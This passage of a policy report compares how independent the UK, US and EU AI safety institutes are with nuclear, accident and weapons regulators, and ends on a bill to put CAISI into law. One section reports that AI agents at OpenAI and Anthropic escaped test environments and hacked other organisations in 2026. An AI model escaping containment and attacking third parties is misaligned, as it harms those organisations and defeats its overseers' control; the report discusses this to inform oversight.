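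In June 2025 the President fired Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, in a two-sentence email. Hanson was the first commissioner a President had fired since the NRC opened, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Three Democratic senators objected in *Murray, Whitehouse, Heinrich Statement on Trump Firing NRC Commissioner Hanson* that the law allowed removal only for cause. The White House gave no cause. A spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Trump himself had first appointed Hanson, in 2020, according to Behr (2025), in *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency’s leadership*, though NPR reported that President Biden had.

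The month before, the President had ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's safety rules and cuts to its staff. Industry executives stood beside him at the signing, including one whose company's reactor design the NRC had rejected for lack of information about possible accidents.

Two of the three NRC commissioners remaining at the time told a Senate hearing that the President could fire them if they got in the way of faster approvals, Gardner reported for Reuters. One of them, Matthew Marzano, said the pressure wouldn't make the NRC approve an unsafe reactor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators fear dismissal if they slow Trump nuclear power plans*. Marzano may well mean it, but readers of future NRC safety findings now know that the signatories thought they might be fired for reaching a different conclusion.

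The NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, told a House committee in 2026 that the agency was not under attack, according to E&E News' *‘Not under attack’*. By September the revision covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. One proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. A letter to Nieh, posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), asked for the scientific basis of each change and for records of staff who had formally disagreed. Some of the old rules may have been too strict, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the NRC dropped a rule for that reason or because the President wanted more reactors. Far fewer people would have questioned the NRC's motives before 2025.

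### Trump v. Slaughter

The legal question reached the Supreme Court through another firing. In 2025 the President removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, because keeping her there didn't fit his administration's priorities. A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, protected FTC commissioners from being removed for that kind of reason. The Court overruled it by six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it.

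The ruling directly covers only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's distinct history. Justice Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the bodies likely to lose their independence.

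Experts disagree on how settled the President's power to remove federal energy commissioners is. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) quotes the law professor Joel Eisen, who thinks no legal doctrine now stops a President from removing any of the commissioners. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School replies that the Supreme Court's ruling doesn't explicitly end their protection. Peskoe is right about the text, but a commissioner would have to be fired and then sue to find out whether the protection still holds, which most people would want to avoid.

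For an AI institute, the ruling creates a trade-off between the power to obtain documents and protection from dismissal. The Court treats an agency as executive when it enforces a law against private parties, for example by making binding rules, judging cases or suing. If Congress gave CAISI power to force developers to hand over documents, the President could probably fire its head at will. A centre that only examined evidence and reported on it would have a better claim to protection, because the Court left open whether it would protect the leaders of a body with no executive power. But that centre would depend on developers' goodwill for access, and its claim would still be uncertain because the Court didn't say where executive power ends.

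Procedural duties look more secure than protection from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedures Congress sets for how agencies work. A law requiring an institute to publish its findings would apply even if the President could fire its director, though a director who feared dismissal might still tone the findings down.

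### The chair of Britain's competition authority

Marcus Bokkerink became chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in 2022 on a five-year contract, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers oust CMA chair*. He left less than three years later, in January 2025. UK Parliament's *The Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), the formal record, says he resigned and the business secretary accepted. The BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair* reported that ministers had pushed him out because the CMA hadn't convinced them it was focused enough on growth. Government sources added that they wanted to send a signal while ministers were trying to attract investors at Davos.

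The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, came close to confirming this. According to Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025), Reeves said Bokkerink had a "different strategic approach" and had recognised the need to make way for someone who shared the government's mission.

His interim replacement was Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business. In the UK government's *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025), ministers presented the appointment as part of their push for growth. They then gave the CMA a "strategic steer" to support growth, which the law firm Macfarlanes describes as a change of direction. Gurr got the permanent job in February 2026, for a five-year term. The news site openDemocracy reports that a parliamentary committee found him competent and independent enough, but complained that he was the only candidate before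 it. The department rejected the criticism.

No minister is known to have told the CMA how to decide a case, and because Bokkerink resigned, no minister had to prove grounds for dismissing him. The government faced a few days of bad headlines. A fixed term for UK AISI's director would probably work the same way, making a removal more visible and embarrassing but not stopping a government that was determined to replace the director.

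### Scoring formal independence

Gilardi's index scores regulators' legal protection from 0 to 1 across five equally weighted dimensions: the head's status, the board's status, relations with government and parliament, control of money and staff, and regulatory powers. Each dimension contains one or more questions, with a fixed score for each answer. A five-year term scores 0.60 and a term of over eight years scores 1.00. A rule that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.67, while dismissal at the appointer's discretion scores 0. For source of income, an agency funded entirely by industry fees scores 1.00 and one funded by government scores 0. Among Gilardi's 106 regulators, the average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83.

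The scores below are this reference's own and involve some judgment. They combine the head and the board into one dimension, as a later summary of the index does, because the three AI bodies have no governing board. The overall score is the average of four dimensions.

| Body | Leaders | Relations with politicians | Money and staff | Powers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | **0.14** |
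| CAISI | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | **0.14** |
| AI Office | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.21** |
| Food Standards Agency | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.25 | **0.36** |
| NRC, as its statute reads | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 1.00 | **0.76** |
| NRC, after the 2025 orders and *Slaughter* | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 1.00 | **0.61** |

If anything, these scores overstate the AI bodies' independence. Gilardi gives a 0 wherever a ministry regulates directly, which would arguably cover all three. Almost half of the score for UK AISI and CAISI comes from a single question, which gives full marks to a body with no formal duty to report to parliament. That makes sense if the concern is interference by legislators, but an attester should earn marks for having a legal duty to report to Parliament or Congress, because it would make findings harder to suppress.

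The NRC's two rows show a bigger problem with averaging, which treats the protections as if each worked separately when they depend on one another. Losing its protection against dismissal lowers the NRC's overall score by only 0.03, because dismissal is one of six questions within one of four dimensions. The rest of the fall reflects White House review of its rules and the orders to reorganise and cut staff. The commissioners' testimony suggests that the threat of dismissal mattered far more than 0.03.

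*Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) also finds conceptual and methodological flaws in the existing indices, including that they count a wide range of powers as independence. A body can have enormous powers and still use them exactly as a minister wants. Because the indices count powers anyway, the NRC keeps 1.00 in the powers column however much control the White House takes.

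### Does protection on paper lead to independence in practice?

UK AISI and CAISI have identical scores, yet in 2026 UK AISI published unflattering results about several American models, while CAISI published no separate assessment of any of them. A comparison of two bodies is weak evidence, but political scientists have studied larger groups.

Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, compared the independence of 16 European regulators in law and in practice. They measured independence in practice by signs such as how often politicians and the regulator were in contact, how much politicians influenced its budget and organisation, and how partisan its appointments were. Legal independence explained about 5% of the variation in independence in practice. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than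 in law, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less so. They conclude that legal protection is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

The weak statistical link is limited evidence, because with only 16 cases the estimate is compatible with both no relationship and a one-for-one relationship. Nearly all the regulators also scored between 0.4 and 0.7 for independence on paper, so the study compares fairly well protected bodies with one another. It doesn't show what would happen if an institute's score rose from 0.14 to 0.5. The named exceptions are better evidence, because they show that a regulator can be either more or less independent in practice than it is on paper.

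By contrast, Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the law set them free?* found that formal independence was an important influence on actual independence. The study used appointments of chief executives at Western European agencies as a stand-in for actual independence. The two studies' findings probably differ because law affects who gets the top job more than it affects everyday contacts and hints.

Gilardi and Maggetti also report that agencies tend to be more independent in practice if they are older or in countries with many "veto players" (parties or institutions that can block a change of policy). UK AISI is three years old, and British ministers moved it to another department on the day they announced the change. With little protection from either age or veto players, it would have to rely on its leaders' character and on ministers' restraint.

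### What developers must give the AI Office

The AI Office is the middle case because it has legal powers that UK AISI and CAISI lack but, much like them, sits inside a political executive.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Developers whose models could pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter promise to give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework within five business days of finalising it. They also promise an unredacted report on each systemic-risk model by the time it goes on sale in the EU, with a short extension in some cases. The public gets at most a summary, with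 sensitive material removed.

The AI Office should therefore have the passages that developers redact for everyone else. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused and has to show compliance another way. But the code allows redactions in the model report where national security law requires them, and American developers could have more to redact as the US government classifies more of its own AI testing.

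The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model through its programming interface or its source code, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act and the EU treaties limit what the AI Office can tell the public. The Act obliges it to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, and the treaties bind its staff to professional secrecy. These duties protect confidential facts, so they probably wouldn't forbid a bare statement that the evidence in a redacted passage supports the developer's claim. Saying that the evidence doesn't support the claim would be riskier, because the company could argue in court that the statement revealed confidential results. The Act doesn't require the AI Office to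 publish its opinion of a model report, and a cautious official would have good reason not to.

### A regulator inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the Commission department responsible for digital policy. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which gives the AI Office some independence from those governments, but not from the commissioners themselves. The enforcement powers legally belong to the Commission, whose members normally take major decisions together, so the commissioners responsible for trade and industry can have a say in a case against a developer.

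The AI Office also has a mild form of the AEC's old problem of promoting the industry it regulated. It has units for safety and compliance, and others that promote AI innovation and robotics.

Its scientific panel of up to 60 experts is a partial remedy. The experts must be independent of AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone. If they suspect that a model poses a systemic risk, they can send the AI Office a formal alert, which can lead to an evaluation. They are better protected than anyone at UK AISI. But the Commission selects them, they can get a developer's documents only by asking the Commission to request them, and their alerts go to the AI Office, not to the public.

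Pressure comes from European companies as well as from Washington. In July 2025 more than 40 European executives asked for a two-year pause in the Act. They included the head of Mistral, the French developer whose models the AI Office supervises. The Commission refused, then proposed in November to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI. It did not propose changing the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

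A competition case shows how such a threat can work inside the Commission. In September 2025 the trade commissioner reportedly held up a fine on Google for fear of upsetting trade talks with Washington. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, though outsiders can't know whether trade pressure also affected the amount.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of the new powers is under way. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October the AI Office began asking about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

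No formal investigation had opened as of 6 December, although some headlines implied that the decision had been made. Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

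The law is also unclear. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. In October, lawyers questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

A formal case against two leading American companies would be good evidence that the Commission will act even when doing so harms diplomatic relations. Delay would be much harder to interpret, because doubt about the research exemption is a good reason to wait, and a commissioner who was actually worried about tariffs could give the same reason.

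## How statutory inspectors vouch for what the public cannot see

The AI Office has barely begun to use its powers, but other inspectors have been vouching for secret material for decades. A statutory inspector is an official with the legal power to enter premises, examine them and demand records, and often a legal duty to report. Britain's nuclear inspectors, American accident investigators and the Pentagon's weapons tester are examples. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gets its powers from treaties instead. The board that oversaw the testing of Huawei's equipment in Britain relied only on an agreement with the company, but its work is the closest parallel to an AI attestation.

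### Britain's nuclear inspectors

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) became a separate public body in 2014, under the Energy Act 2013. Ministers appoint its chair and the other non-executive board members, and the ONR appoints the inspectors. An inspector can enter a nuclear site, take samples, copy documents, require staff to answer questions and order the operator to stop dangerous activities. Ministers can't normally tell the ONR how to decide a case, though they can intervene on national security grounds.

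The Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes summaries of its inspections with the sensitive parts removed. It also gives each site one of three public ratings: routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced attention. Local residents can therefore learn that inspectors are worried about a site's security without learning its specific weaknesses.

Sellafield, a state-owned site in north-west England, holds the world's largest store of civil plutonium. In December 2023 the Guardian reported that hackers linked to Russia and China had got into its computer networks. The government and Sellafield Ltd, the company that runs the site, denied this. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had already placed the site's cyber security under significantly enhanced attention. It then prosecuted the company, which pleaded guilty to security failings between 2019 and 2023. In October 2024 a court fined the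 company £332,500. The ONR said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

That reassurance was more credible because it came from a body that was taking a government-owned company to court at the time. But the failings had lasted four years, and "no evidence" means less if the site kept poor records of who had been on its networks. Outsiders can't check how good those records were.

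The Ministry of Defence has an internal regulator for nuclear safety in the armed forces. It published that regulator's annual reports for about a decade, then stopped in 2017, citing national security. The ministry may have had good reasons, but nobody outside it could overrule the decision.

### How the IAEA words what it knows

The IAEA checks that countries aren't turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. A board of 35 governments appoints the agency's director general, subject to approval by the full membership, and must approve its inspectors. A country can reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced.

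Countries declare their nuclear material in confidence. Inspectors then count and weigh it, and leave cameras and seals behind. An optional agreement, the additional protocol, gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In 2024 they carried out over 3,000 checks at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

The detailed reports are confidential, though journalists often obtain them. The public gets a yearly statement, which the board has to release. It reveals nobody's declaration, but it gives each country one of a few standard conclusions. The IAEA gave these for 2024:

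| Conclusion | Countries | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 | Only what a thorough search could miss |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities, and the search for undeclared material continues | 61 | Whether the country is hiding any |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities, and the country has no additional protocol | 31 | The same, with fewer rights to look |
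| Items under inspection remained in peaceful activities | 3 (India, Israel, Pakistan) | Everything outside the agreement |
| Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left inspection under the agreed rules | 5 (the recognised nuclear powers) | Everything else, including weapons |
| No conclusion | 15 | Everything |

The distinction between "all" and "declared" comes from a failure in Iraq. During the 1980s inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iraq's declared material was where it should be. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large secret weapons programme. Their statements about the declared material had been accurate, but many people had taken them as reassurance about Iraq as a whole. The IAEA drew up the additional protocol in 1997 so that inspectors could look for anything a country had not declared.

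An AI attester could repeat that mistake by confirming that every redacted passage in a system card is accurate when the card omits the developer's worst test result.

The IAEA's grades depend on access as well as findings. A country without an additional protocol can't get the top grade however well it behaves, so a lower grade isn't an accusation. The 15 countries with no conclusion have an old form of agreement meant for places with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA explains in a footnote that this agreement suspends their duty to provide a first inventory and the inspectors' right to check. The agency used to draw conclusions about such countries anyway, but it stopped because it had no credible basis for them.

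Two cases from 2025 show how well the IAEA's graded conclusions work when inspectors can't verify everything. In Ukraine, the war kept the agency from verifying some material. It withheld the top grade but still gave the lower one, and found nothing to suggest a weapons risk, according to an EU statement (2026). The agency drew no conclusion about material at several Iranian sites. The United States and Israel had attacked Iranian facilities in June 2025, and Iran has since kept inspectors out of almost everywhere except the Bushehr power plant.

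AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the IAEA admitted it could give no information on the size or location of Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. The missing material includes 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by four governments.

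Because the agency worded its statement honestly instead of leaving Iran out, readers know what it can no longer monitor, though this didn't get the inspectors back in.

The IAEA's inspectors also leave decisions about a country to the agency's board, which is made up of member governments. The board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. This separation gives the inspectors some distance from the politics, although Iran has accused the agency of bias.

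### The centre that read Huawei's source code

The Chinese company Huawei sells equipment that runs phone and internet networks, and its source code is a trade secret. British officials worried about what the code might contain, so in November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where testers could read it. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the testers, who needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. The testers reported their findings to the phone companies and the government.

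Parliament's intelligence committee had assumed that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, ran the centre. When members learned that Huawei did, they called it "self-policing" and asked for GCHQ staff instead. *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (UK Government, 2013) records their criticisms.

The National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, looked into this and disagreed. In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), he argued that outsiders would struggle to get full access because Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers. Taxpayers might also become liable if GCHQ came between Huawei and its customers. He left the testers on Huawei's payroll, but recommended that GCHQ lead in choosing senior staff and that a new board oversee the centre.

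The board began work in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Members tried to agree, but GCHQ could decide if they didn't, so Huawei had no veto. The board reported every year to the National Security Adviser, who controlled who received the report.

The HCSEC Oversight Board advised in its *2016 Annual Report* that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, in its *Annual Report*, it could give "only limited assurance" of that.

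The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) repeated the lower grade and explained why. During 2018 the centre, which had 38 staff, finished 39 evaluations of single products and three of products working together in a network. It told the phone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, including basic errors such as default passwords. Huawei had made no material progress on the previous year's problems. It had promised to spend $2 billion on better engineering, which the board described as a budget for "as yet unspecified activities".

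Perhaps the most important finding for AI was that the testers couldn't be sure the code they examined in Banbury matched the software in Britain's networks. A computer turns source code into the file that runs on a machine, and Huawei's process for doing this was so disorderly that the centre couldn't reliably reproduce it. Two years later, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* reported that Huawei had supplied matching code for eight product builds.

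By "limited assurance", the board meant that the long-term risks might become hard to manage. It was not judging how secure the networks were at the time. The NCSC didn't believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

The report did not confirm that Huawei's equipment was free of "backdoors" (hidden ways in), although the company's chairman, Guo Ping, then announced that it had (Huawei, 2019). The NCSC had given its view of the defects the testers found, and nobody could yet prove that the tested code was the code in use. An AI developer would also be tempted to present a cautious grade as full approval, so an attester needs to publish its own wording in full.

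### Who audited the centre's independence

The government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to audit the centre each year. They checked whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre's finances, hiring, purchasing, choice of products or reports. In the 2019 report, their only formal finding was a minor one, that Huawei sometimes delivered code and equipment late. Huawei had 30 days to supply source code and 12 weeks for hardware.

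The board had agreed not to ask the auditors whether the testers were competent, or whether a company should own the centre that tests its products. The audit also covered only the centre's independence from Huawei. Nobody audited whether ministers or GCHQ put pressure on the centre over its results, and government pressure is the bigger worry for UK AISI and CAISI.

Company funding clearly didn't stop the centre from embarrassing the company. Political pressure is harder to rule out, and it could have favoured or hurt Huawei. In 2013 the government called trade with China a key part of its growth plan, which gave it a reason to welcome reassurance about Huawei. By 2019 it was reviewing which suppliers to allow into new networks, under strong American pressure to exclude Huawei. No evidence suggests that political pressure in either direction affected the board's grades, and the 2019 report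 contains enough technical detail for experts to judge whether the lower grade was reasonable.

The arrangement later weakened. In 2020, uncertainty about a planned telecoms security law led to a contractual problem that in practice limited the NCSC's choice of which products the centre tested. American sanctions forced the centre to move into a new company and made the NCSC doubt that it could give enough assurance about some future products.

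Then the reports stopped appearing. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph story that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had decided not to publish them. The board's terms gave control over distribution to the National Security Adviser, not the culture secretary. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* says it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the reports. Huawei equipment could stay in some British networks until 2027, so the public lost the yearly assessment while the risk remained.

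### Investigators who don't make the rules

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, but the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules for flying, so the NTSB can say that a bad rule contributed to a crash without criticising its own work. Congress took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s for much the same reason.

The President nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They serve five-year terms, and no more than three can come from one party. The board's investigators can enter premises, inspect records and issue subpoenas. Members vote on major reports in public meetings, and the law requires the board to publish its findings, so no minister can lawfully block publication.

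Manufacturers and airlines usually take part in an investigation because they know their aircraft best. They lend engineers and hand over data, but lawyers and insurers can't join. The companies may propose conclusions but don't help write the NTSB's analysis, and they can't release information from the investigation without permission. When a Boeing executive discussed an unfinished investigation with journalists in June 2024, the NTSB cut off the company's access to information from it.

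That investigation also showed that a subpoena can't produce missing records. A panel had blown off a Boeing 737 in flight, and the NTSB wanted the factory's record of work on the panel. Boeing said it couldn't find one, and the factory's security video had been overwritten. An AI attester with every legal power would have the same problem if a developer hadn't kept logs of what its models did.

Congress decided in advance that the NTSB can't release cockpit voice recordings but can publish the relevant parts of a transcript, so neither the airline nor a politician makes that choice after a crash.

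The NTSB's findings had a lot of credibility after a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Within six weeks it reported that planes and helicopters had come close to each other around that airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years. The FAA already had the data but hadn't acted on them. An investigator inside the FAA might have found the same pattern, but reporting it would have meant accusing a boss of missing it.

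In May 2025 President Trump removed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chair, from the board. The law allowed removal only for cause, and the White House gave no public reason. Brown sued, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* has since weakened protections of this kind. No public evidence connects the removal to any of the board's findings, and the board kept publishing. Still, readers now have to wonder whether the remaining members feel as free as they did before.

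### The Pentagon's tester

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether new American weapons work in realistic conditions. The office is part of the Defense Department, which buys the weapons, so its position is closer to that of CAISI and UK AISI than the NTSB's is. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam.

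The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent. By law, the director can see any department records the job requires and reports to both Congress and the Defense Secretary. For major weapons, the director must tell Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the results show that the weapon is fit for combat. These are separate judgments because a tester can honestly report that a weapon passed a test that was too easy. Readers of AI system cards would often want to know whether the tests were adequate, too.

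The office has contradicted its own department. In August 2016 the Air Force declared its first F-35 fighters ready for combat. A week later the office's director, Michael Gilmore, warned that the programme was on course to fail to deliver the aircraft's full abilities, in a memo that reached the press.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader (Washington Times, 2025). He also ended contractor support and chose a new head for the office. In the order, he predicted that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

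Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the effects a year later. An appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives these figures:

| | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Weapons programmes on the oversight list | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) |

In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress cited a larger drop, from 126 civilian posts to 30, but left out the partial recovery. GAO also found that several factors had shortened the oversight list, so the staff cuts don't fully explain why it shrank.

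According to GAO, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. For about two months they also couldn't access test data that a contractor had managed. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the auditors as saying that the cuts limit the "depth and breadth of oversight". The changes did streamline some processes.

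Weapons programmes could already bypass the tester. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route were on the oversight list in February 2026. Staff feared that the armed services could use such routes to avoid testing. An AI developer could similarly avoid testing by calling a new model a minor update.

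By 31 July 2026 the department had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. The members of Congress argued that the law requires a public report. The passage they quote requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version, which isn't quite a duty to keep it online. Hegseth could reduce what the public learns without changing any test results. A cut like this leaves the legal duty to report in place, but the report will cover fewer weapons and its writers will know less about them.

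### What would work for AI

Graded wording would transfer most easily, because it needs no new powers. Take the invented trial again, in which a developer concludes that its model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons. An attester could tie its wording to its access, as the IAEA does:

| What the attester has examined | The most it could honestly say if all goes well |
|---|---|
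| Too little to judge | "We can't draw a conclusion." |
| The unredacted system card | "The redacted passage matches the developer's description." |
| The card and the trial's raw data | "The data we saw support the conclusion." |
| Those, plus a search of the developer's other test records | "We found no unreported results that contradict it." |
| All of that, plus the model and safeguards now in use | "The conclusion held for this version on this date." |

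An attester would report any problem it found, such as the one in the invented trial's raw data, at whichever level it reached. Fixed grades would also make political pressure a little easier to spot, because an institute that gave a high grade with little access would be breaking its own published rule. The grades wouldn't help if the institute lied about what it had seen.

AI is harder to assess than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, and governments have agreed how much of it would make a bomb. There is no such agreement on how much help to a novice counts as "meaningful", so an institute vouching for an AI model would have to use more judgment, and a minister would have more room to influence that judgment.

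Another obstacle is that AI models are replaced quickly. The NCSC wanted the Banbury centre to examine every relevant Huawei product at least once every two years. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general release in July 2026, and by late September UK AISI was reporting on GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, an attestation that took a year would describe a model that few people still used.

One part of the Huawei problem should be easier with AI models. A model's weights are files, and a short digital fingerprint can show whether the files an attester tested are identical to those the developer runs. But the developer can change the filters, instructions and tools around a model without changing its weights. The fingerprint would still match, even though the model might behave quite differently.

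The Banbury centre needed almost 40 people for one company. UK AISI has a larger technical staff, but they cover the whole industry and also do research. Darroch found a shortage of people with the right skills in 2013, and vetting each new recruit typically took six months. The Pentagon's experience suggests that when there are too few skilled people, officials end up judging things they don't understand.

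The right to enter premises would help AI inspectors less than it helps nuclear inspectors, because a model, unlike a reactor, can run in several countries at once. A British inspector who entered a company's London office might find neither the model nor its logs. Powers to obtain records and question staff would be more useful, especially for checking claims about how a company uses its own models, which testing can't settle.

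Under the Banbury arrangement, Huawei brought its code to the inspectors, which suggests another way to handle location. No law required this, but Huawei wanted to keep selling to British networks and had a reputation to repair. UK AISI's access is also voluntary, but the leading AI developers probably depend on British goodwill much less than Huawei did.

The NTSB's methods would suit AI incidents better than AI releases. After a model does something harmful, a developer could lend engineers and hand over logs while outsiders wrote the analysis. Investigators would have a definite event to explain and more time than before a release. But a model's misbehaviour, unlike a plane crash, may go unnoticed.

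| Body | Who appoints its leaders | What it can demand | What it publishes | Who can stop publication | What its word was worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONR | Ministers appoint the chair | Entry, documents, answers, a halt to dangerous work | Inspection summaries and site ratings | The ONR, or ministers on security grounds | Prosecuted state-owned Sellafield |
| IAEA | Its member governments | Declarations and inspections, as far as treaties allow | Yearly graded conclusions | Its board of governments | Missed Iraq's secret programme, but was frank about Iran |
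| Huawei oversight board | The National Security Adviser appoints the chair | Source code and equipment, by agreement | Yearly graded assurance until 2021 | The National Security Adviser, and reportedly a minister | Lowered its grade despite company funding |
| NTSB | The President, with the Senate | Entry, records, testimony | Full accident reports | Nobody outside the board, lawfully | Exposed the FAA's missed warnings |
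| DOT&E | The President, with the Senate | Any relevant Pentagon records | Unclassified reports to Congress | Nobody can lawfully block the report to Congress, but the department took past reports offline | Contradicted the Air Force, then lost most of its staff |
| UK AISI | The government | Nothing | Test results it chooses to release | Ministers | Disclosed misbehaviour during its own tests |
| CAISI | The Commerce Department | Nothing | Since 2025, assessments of Chinese models only | The Commerce Department and, in practice, the White House | Said nothing publicly about Fable's safeguards |

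## Proposals to make the institutes more credible

The reform that has advanced furthest in Washington would write CAISI into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish but would leave it exposed to most forms of political pressure.

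### A statute for CAISI

The bill would keep the centre inside NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's head, would appoint the director. The bill sets no fixed term for the director and no limits on dismissal, so the Secretary could replace a director as quickly as the department replaced Collin Burns in April. The law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

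Transformer argued in July that a statute would help insulate CAISI from political influence. It would protect the centre's existence, because an administration could no longer close it by memo, but it would do much less to protect what the centre publishes. Under the bill, the director "may" release an evaluation, but nobody is required to. The clause does name the director as the person who decides, so a director who resisted political pressure could cite it.

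A bigger problem for attestation is a confidentiality clause that would keep anything a developer gave CAISI from becoming public without the developer's consent. A strict reading might stop CAISI from reporting that a redacted passage fails to support the developer's claim, since the report would reveal something about the passage. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence stating that CAISI's own conclusions don't count as the developer's information.

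The bill does more to address which systems the institute tests. It would require the director to evaluate frontier systems from American developers as well as those from foreign adversaries, although tests of American systems would still depend on voluntary agreements. The committee also added a duty to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves. This touches on developers' internal use of their models, which neither government's institute publicly examines.

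The bill would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The full amount would give CAISI about a third more than the roughly $15 million it has now. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, thought the right figure might be higher than the amendments proposed (Babin, *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*).

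More money wouldn't make the centre more independent, because the same people would control it.

### The larger bills

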